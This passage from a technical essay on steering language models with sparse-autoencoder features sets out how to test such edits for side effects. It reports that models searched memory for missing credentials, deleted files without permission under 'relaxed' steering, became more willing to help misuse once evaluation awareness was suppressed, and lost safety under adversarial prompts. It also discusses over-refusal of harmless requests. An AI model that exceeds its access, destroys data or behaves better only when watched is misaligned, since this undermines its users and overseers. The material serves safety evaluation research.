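Low collateral is of little use if the feature doesn't produce its own concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text that the model reads, from output features, which make the model write about something. They start by listing the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would favour if it went straight to the model's final step. Two scores then use this list:

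- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear on the list.
- The output score is high if amplifying the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", makes one of the listed tokens a likely next word.

In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

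Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were usually low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often appear together with their top listed token. Steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and steering with one for "mission" made it write "statement". When a feature has a high input score, a researcher can therefore test the words that usually come next to the target in text. A researcher who chose neighbours by similarity of meaning would not have picked "lenses" for "contact".

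Filtering by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark in which another model grades the steered text from 0 to 2, features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.293 without a filter and 0.546 once those with output scores below 0.1 were removed. In layer 31 the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores in the original AxBench study, not with their own unfiltered run. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

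The benchmark measures whether the text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, so a high output score is evidence that steering with a feature works, but not that it leaves neighbouring concepts unchanged.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

People often choose features because their labels are clear. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with clearer features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They scored interpretability by whether a language model, given a description of a feature, could predict which texts activate it, and they scored steering with AxBench.

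The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was −0.22 at an L0 of 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so that could easily be chance.

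Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much they change the model's confidence. For each feature, they amplified it and measured the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely next token. They favoured features that changed $C_k$ the most in either direction. The average steering score in Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 with no selection to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, although the average scores for the three models are only 13% to 41% higher. Part of the gain may also come from the procedure, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

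After selection, the link with interpretability seemed to vanish, with a correlation of −0.069. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the correlation is with each SAE's percentage gain rather than its final steering score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain.

For side effects, the more serious problem is that the confidence measure would be high for any feature that changes the output a lot, including one that disrupts the model or shifts ten neighbouring concepts along with its target. The steering score should detect gibberish, but it would not detect the shifts in neighbouring concepts.

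### Measuring the effects first and building a better vector

Instead of looking for a feature that already steers cleanly, a researcher can measure what many directions do and construct a new one. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, introduced an early method of this kind, SAE-Targeted Steering. It works in four steps:

1. Add a steering vector to the model and generate many short texts. The strength of each vector is set so that it raises the model's prediction error by the same amount.
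2. Run the texts back through the model and an SAE, and record how much the average activation of every feature differs from its value on unsteered text.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors $x$ and fit a linear formula, $\hat{y} = xM + b$, that predicts the changes in all 16,384 features.
4. To steer towards feature $j$, use the vector

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

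Here $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for feature $j$, so the first term points in the direction that should raise that feature the most. The vector $b$ contains the changes the formula predicts regardless of the steering vector, and the second term is meant to counteract them.

Chalnev and colleagues tested their method on nine topics in Gemma-2-2B. Another model graded whether the text was on topic and whether it was coherent, and they multiplied the two grades. Their method averaged 0.360 at its best strength, compared with 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions and 0.217 for the difference between average activations on contrasting texts. The largest gain was for London, from 0.006 to 0.538. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the average advantage was smaller (0.338, against 0.218 for decoder directions and 0.253 for the contrast method), and the contrast method scored highest on four topics.

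The formula does not explicitly protect other features, since its first term depends only on the target. Chalnev and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach, using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector with the desired effects, but it averaged only 0.120. They suggest that their own formula protects other features indirectly, because a vector that disturbs many features reaches the fixed increase in error at a low strength and so appears in the data with small effects. That is plausible, but the grades cover only topic and coherence, so the study does not show how much less the neighbours moved. At high strengths, the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

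The measurements show which other concepts change when a model is steered with each feature. Steering with the wedding feature also increased the activation of features for wedding invitations, marriage, visiting relatives and female family members. One would expect most of these changes in any text about weddings. Steering with a feature that fired on months, as in "1st of January", produced the digits of years instead of more months.

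Decoder cosine would have missed many of these links. In an earlier Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues grouped wedding-related features in two ways, by similar decoder directions and by similar measured effects. Both groups included "marriage", "wife" and "husband". Only the group based on effects included "ceremony", "venue", "bride and groom" and eight others, while only the group based on cosine included "parents" and "siblings". They chose the members of the group by eye, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often cosine fails.

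The method requires a lot of computation for a step meant to precede the intervention. Measuring every feature in the SAE once, with 896 texts of 32 tokens each for every feature, requires generating about 470 million tokens.

### Adding a feature's neighbours on purpose

A crowded direction is a warning in Duan's study, but it can also be an opportunity. If the nearby features are fragments of the same concept, a researcher who wants to amplify that concept should include them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, do this for behaviours such as writing in a positive tone or avoiding toxic language:

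1. Rank the features by how differently they activate on good and bad examples of the behaviour.
2. Keep a pool of candidates several times larger than the number of features needed.
3. Go down the ranking. Add each feature to a core set, together with its nearest neighbours in the pool by decoder cosine, until there are enough features.
4. Multiply each neighbour's strength by its highest cosine with any core feature, so that distant neighbours count for less.

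The largest gain in the main experiments was in Llama-2-7B, where the share of successfully detoxified outputs rose from 80.8% to 85.3% with one of the four ranking methods. In Gemma-3-12B, the method helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and fluency hardly changed. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered detoxification success in Gemma-2-2B by 2 to 6 points, so the choice of neighbours mattered.

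Some of the neighbours are related in meaning, but in the following examples the least related pairs had the highest cosines. A feature for strong anger had neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotion, with cosines of about 0.2. A feature for differing values in relationships had neighbours for women's health at work (0.54) and programming errors (0.44), and a feature for medical test results had one for punctuation marks (0.44).

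The labels may be wrong, and the features may share a function that the labels don't describe. If the labels are right, a researcher who reduces toxicity this way may also change how the model writes about women's health or code. Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency but not effects on other concepts, so it is unclear whether including neighbours causes more side effects or fewer.

### What random dictionaries imply about decoder distances

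Crowding and neighbour selection both depend on the distances between decoder directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to be careful about reading meaning into those distances. They trained SAEs in which part of the dictionary had to stay random:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value.
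- With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features fire stay random.

The table compares the best of these with an ordinary SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the test described earlier that changes one attribute of a city while keeping the others the same.

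| Test | Partly random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training still helped on many tests. In 30 comparisons across two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at identifying concepts with one feature in 21, and at causal editing in 20. In one layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, about the score of an edit that does nothing, so we can't tell from those scores whether training matters.

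The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the high score for causal editing, is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept orthogonal to that value, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same concept would have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other, far above the 0.02 of a random pair. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the starting value to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with the concept, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

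The fully frozen decoder's directions were uniformly random, so any closeness between "dog" and "cat" was due to chance. This dictionary still scored 0.67 for finding a concept with one feature, compared with 0.72 for the trained one, though its causal editing score was much lower, at 0.56. A dictionary can therefore identify concepts fairly well even if the distances between its decoder directions are meaningless, so a good score on that test is no reason to trust those distances.

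Results on artificial data support the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while explaining 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43%. If real SAEs miss rare concepts in the same way, a feature could look isolated only because the dictionary has no direction for its closest neighbours.

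Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. The results also do not refute the predictions based on crowding, which Duan checked against measured effects. But those effects were movements of SAE features, and a partly random dictionary would also produce a count of moved features. Predicting changes in labelled concepts, such as the accuracy of answers about cats after steering "dog", would be a better test of whether crowding predicts damage to neighbouring concepts.

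## How to test for side effects before a safety use

A forecast can rule out some features, but anyone who wants to rely on an edited model for safety still has to test what the edit did. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), distinguish three kinds of specificity, according to what an intervention should leave alone:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
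- Control specificity: behaviour closely related to the target stays the same.
- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also stays the same under changed conditions, for example when someone is trying to trick the model.

In a review of twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, eight had tested general ability, two had tested closely related behaviour, and none had tested it under changed conditions.

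### Steering against needless refusals

Models trained for safety sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse such requests less often, using directions computed from labelled examples rather than SAE features. They compared five methods, all designed or adapted to preserve a related behaviour, the refusal of requests that really are harmful.

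The table shows the change averaged across the five methods, in points out of 100. The safety score is 100 minus a harm score that another model assigned to the answers.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7 | −3 | −4 | −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +8 | −7 | 0 | −13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +27 | −3 | −5 | −10 |
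| Gemma-2-2B | +13 | 0 | +4 | −14 |

Results on the first two checks were mostly good. Most of Qwen's fall on MMLU came from one method, which lost 29 points, and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by only about 1 point on average. Under adversarial prompts, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by about 16 points on average. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped from 55 to 25.

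The second check was easier to pass than the third because Goyal and Daumé's tuning of the steering already protected ordinary refusals but used no adversarial prompts. They chose the strength and position that gave the largest gap between how many harmless and how many harmful requests the model answered. A fair test needs some neighbouring concepts and conditions that were not used to tune the intervention.

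Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial text makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so that steering towards compliance affects both. Their evidence is a plot of the two main directions of variation, which leaves out most of what the activations contain. They also warn that tuning on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

### Scores that hide side effects

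A single score can improve even when an intervention doesn't work as intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which aggregate scores did not show.

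A bias score can improve even when the number of stereotyped completions stays the same. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences about nurses, and 40 completions fit the stereotype, 30 go against it and 30 are about something else. The bias score is the stereotyped share of the completions that take a side, which is 40 out of 70, or 57%. After steering, the counts are 40, 45 and 15. The score falls to 47%, although the model produces as many stereotyped completions as before and only half as many unrelated ones.

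A broad benchmark can hide damage simply by averaging. Take a hypothetical edit that costs 12 points on neighbouring concepts and 1 point on everything else. If neighbours make up 5% of the benchmark, its average falls by

$$0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.55 \text{ points}$$

An edit that lowered scores by 1 point everywhere would have lowered the average by 1 point, so the severe damage to neighbouring concepts lowers it by only another 0.55. Questions about neighbours would have to make up more than a third of the test before the average fell by 5 points. Scoring each group of neighbours separately solves this problem.

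### Write down the expected changes first

Suppose a developer wants to suppress a feature for flattery, meaning praise the user hasn't earned. Before running anything, the developer lists the concepts to test and what should happen to each.

| Behaviour | Relation to flattery | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a weak poem brilliant | Child | Must become rarer (entailed) |
| Praise in general | Parent | May become rarer, but only because flattery does |
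| Praising work that is good | Sibling | Should stay the same |
| An enthusiastic tone | Associate | Some decline is likely (associated) |
| Solving equations | Distant | Should stay the same |

Listing the entailed changes first keeps the developer from counting the loss of flattering remarks about poems as damage, or excusing the loss of deserved praise as intended. The developer also needs an estimate of how large the associated changes should be. A model retrained without the relevant texts would give the best estimate, if the budget allows it.

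The developer can list the parents and siblings by hand and find the associates by counting which concepts appear together in text. They should then split the list at random, use one half to choose the feature and its strength, and keep the other half for the final test.

### Sweep the strength, and compare at equal effect

Testing at only one strength can even give the wrong direction for an effect. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which an early version of the model lacked the credentials to finish a programming task and searched the computer's memory for them. Researchers replayed the session while steering an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code.

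Strongly amplifying this feature often made the model stop searching, call the task unsafe and refuse, well before the output became incoherent. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then tried ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely and stronger amplification made it less likely again.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval dominates at high strengths. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, although the highest cosine similarities were only 0.13. The researchers scored searching and refusing separately. If they had scored only searching, suppression and strong amplification would have looked equally good, even though only suppression left the model willing to do the task.

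Sweeping the strength also makes comparisons between methods fair. The numbers below are invented.

| Strength | Flattery removed by the feature | Loss on its worst neighbour | Flattery removed by a supervised direction | Loss on its worst neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1 point | 30% | 1 point |
| 4 | 40% | 2 points | 60% | 3 points |
| 6 | 60% | 5 points | 70% | 8 points |
| 8 | 65% | 14 points | 72% | 17 points |

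The developer cares about how much flattery is removed, and removing 60% of it lowers the score by 5 points with the feature but only 3 with the supervised direction. The feature seems to do less harm only when the two are compared at the same strength, for strengths above 2. In the sweep, raising the strength from 6 to 8 removes almost no more flattery and nearly triples the damage, much as the last small increase did in Phi-3 Mini.

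A weak intervention can still score well on the ratio of intended change to side effects, because it barely changes anything. Siu and colleagues report such a ratio, measuring the intended change as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed. One method reached ratios above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, among the best in the study, yet no method closed even 20% of the gap on bias. The selectivity score in the grammar experiment is also a ratio, so it needs the same care.

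### Match the controls to the intervention

Random features show how much damage any intervention of this size would do, but only if they are about as active as the features being tested. Zeroing a feature that rarely fires does little harm, whatever it represents. When Hoang and colleagues removed groups of features involved in copying, translation and rule-following, they compared each group with 20 random groups of the same size, whose features fired about as often and as strongly.

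In the ReLU SAE, removing five features chosen for a copying task lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, but removing comparable random features lowered it by 1.7 points on average. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the full drop to the chosen features, when the comparison supports attributing only about three-fifths of it to them. In another test, accuracy after removing random groups had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a single control group could have been misleading.

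For clamping, each random control feature should also move the activation as far as the chosen feature does on the same tokens. The developer should leave features for the listed neighbours out of the controls, because including them would make damage to those neighbours look normal.

The test should also include a supervised direction and a prompt that asks the model not to flatter. If either removes as much flattery with less harm, there is little reason to use the SAE feature. A prompt can also have side effects, and a user may be able to get the model to ignore it, so the prompt needs the same checks as the feature.

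### Vary the contexts, and let the model write at length

Because a feature's effects change from prompt to prompt, ten questions in different formats are a better test than a hundred questions in the same format. For a flattery feature, the prompts could include a school essay, a business plan, a message from an upset user and a conversation with a user who keeps asking for approval. Some prompts should be in other languages or come late in a long conversation.

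Tests that use short answers can miss rare failures. If steering has a 0.1% chance of making the model fail at each token, independently of the other tokens, about 3% of 30-token answers will fail, compared with about 63% of 1,000-token answers. A multiple-choice test that reads one token would almost never detect this. Siu and colleagues found little effect on reasoning about long documents, but that result is for long inputs rather than long outputs.

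Generating long sessions takes a lot of compute, but researchers can avoid starting each one from the beginning. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic cut real programming sessions off just before the action and had the model continue under different kinds of steering. This concentrates testing where a change matters most, but it can miss failures that steering would have caused earlier in the session.

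The final test also has to be run on the model that people will use. In the Mythos Preview work, the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A smaller or earlier model can still help choose a method. Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods was stable across three sizes of Qwen model, although the magnitude of the effects varied.

### Ask enough questions, and report the worst neighbour

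A separate score for each neighbour means fewer questions per score. With 400 questions at 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the original and edited models is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6 points, if one treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. A real loss of 3 points would be lost in the noise. Getting the margin down to 3 points would take about 1,800 questions for every neighbour. Anthropic decided against larger samples in its 2024 bias experiments because of the computing cost.

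Paired scoring gets more out of the same questions. The researcher gives both models the same ones and looks only at those where the result changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right, out of $n$. The loss and its approximate margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

If 16 of 400 answers got worse and 4 got better, the loss is 3 points with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing helps because hard questions are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Hoang and colleagues used a paired test, McNemar's test, which calculates how often coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 16 to 4, that is about 1% of the time.

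The benefit depends on how many answers change. If 36 answers got worse and 24 got better, the loss would again be 3 points, but the margin of error would be 3.8 points. Random sampling adds changes in both directions, so both models should always choose the most likely token in this part of the test.

The report should give the worst neighbour's loss as well as the average, because one badly damaged neighbour can make an edit unacceptable. But the largest of many measured losses is partly due to chance. If an edit harmed none of 20 neighbours, and each was tested on 400 questions before the edit and a different 400 after it, the worst would still appear, on average, to have lost about 6 percentage points. A researcher can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to find the worst neighbour and the other half to measure its loss.

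### What laboratories have done

Anthropic has published the clearest cases of steering internal features in alignment tests. Most concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would seem safer than it is, so researchers suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

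When researchers edit a feature to test a model's safety rather than to change a product, a side effect can lead them to a wrong conclusion about safety. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers steered along SAE features related to evaluations. Anthropic also used SAE features in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The Mythos Preview card gives the most detail on controls. Researchers suppressed three vectors in an early version of the model: one for recognising a test, one for noticing that someone is monitoring the outputs, and one for behaving differently when observed. They computed these from contrasting prompts, so they were not SAE features. The experiment had several safeguards:

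- The control vectors came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but no connection to alignment, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.
- The researchers scaled the vectors in the same way and used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting at which odd or broken outputs remained negligible.
- They scored several kinds of bad behaviour separately and gave 95% confidence intervals.

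Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. The control vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out a side effect on a neighbouring concept, because trains are unrelated to both tests and misuse. A vector for another concept from the same kind of scenario, such as urgency, would have been a closer control.

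Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 also made the model more willing to help with misuse, and thezvi discusses two explanations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the steering also made it worse at spotting bad requests. If the second explanation is right, the increase is a side effect, and we can infer little from it about behaviour outside tests. The blogger thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to have the steered model sort requests into harmful and harmless ones. Lower accuracy than before the steering would support the second explanation.

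Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extends the approach to a model's awareness that its work will be graded. Steering against this awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in programming tasks. Again, a researcher has to decide whether the change shows how the model would behave without a grader or is a side effect of the steering.

Laboratories do not always report such effects clearly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In automated audits of that model, a judge using readings of the model's internals found that evaluation awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives almost no information on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Steering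 could help answer that question, but only if researchers can rule out side effects on the behaviour they are measuring.

### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

Measurements can show how large an edit's side effects are, but deciding whether they are acceptable takes judgment. So does choosing the units, because a small absolute change can matter for safety. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before an edit and 98% afterwards, it gives twice as many harmful answers. Siu and colleagues measure side effects as absolute changes, partly because they consider the practical impact of a 1% change from a baseline of 99% negligible.

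Similarly, in the refusal experiment, one method lowered the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary harmful requests from 97 to 93, which Goyal and Daumé did not count as statistically significant. But the harm score more than doubled, from 3 to 7. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a loss is small. To claim that an edit lowers the score by less than 3 points, a developer has to show that the whole margin of error for the drop lies below 3.

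The developer usually decides how much loss on neighbouring concepts is acceptable, although the loss may affect other people. If suppressing dangerous biology also weakens ordinary virology, the public may be safer while students and vaccine researchers get worse answers. The developer could ask these users which neighbouring concepts matter most to them, then set a limit on the loss for each concept before seeing the results, so that the limit can't be raised to fit the measured loss.

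People can object to a loss only if they know about it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a narrow set of cases, Fable 5 would respond to requests about developing frontier AI models with altered queries and steering, without telling the user. A researcher asking about a nearby topic could not have told a side effect of this hidden steering from an ordinary mistake. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Anthropic now visibly sends such requests to an older model.

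### The list of neighbours is never complete

An edit may harm something that isn't on the list of concepts to test, however long the list is. When researchers steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Few people would have thought to test whether amplifying "relaxed" makes a model more likely to delete files without permission.

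Anthropic's emotion vectors may stand for something like emotions, or for the kinds of situation in which those emotions usually occur. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that Anthropic does not report the vectors and SAE features together for the most important episodes, so the question remains open. If the vectors stand for situations, a list of neighbouring emotions would miss many of the concepts at risk.

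Some checks do not need a list of neighbouring concepts. For example, Siu and colleagues excluded strong settings by capping the average KL divergence (a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved) at 0.1. But an average can hide large changes on a few prompts. A divergence of 2 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest would just pass, even though a divergence of 2 could mean that a token the model was certain to choose now has a probability of only 14%. Looking at the prompts with the largest changes would reveal more than the average does, and could suggest new neighbours to test.

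The developer can also test neighbours drawn at random from a large pool of possible ones, which supports a claim about the whole pool. If 59 random neighbours all stay within the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pool exceed it, because otherwise the chance of all 59 staying within it would be below 5%. This assumes that each test is precise enough to detect a loss above the limit. The claim covers only the pool, so the developer could still miss a link as unexpected as the one between calm and deleted files.

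Given this objection, a developer can't claim that an edit has no side effects, but testing is still useful. The objection is also a reason to prefer interventions that a developer can reverse, such as clamping, because the developer can keep checking for new kinds of damage after release and switch the edit off if any appear.
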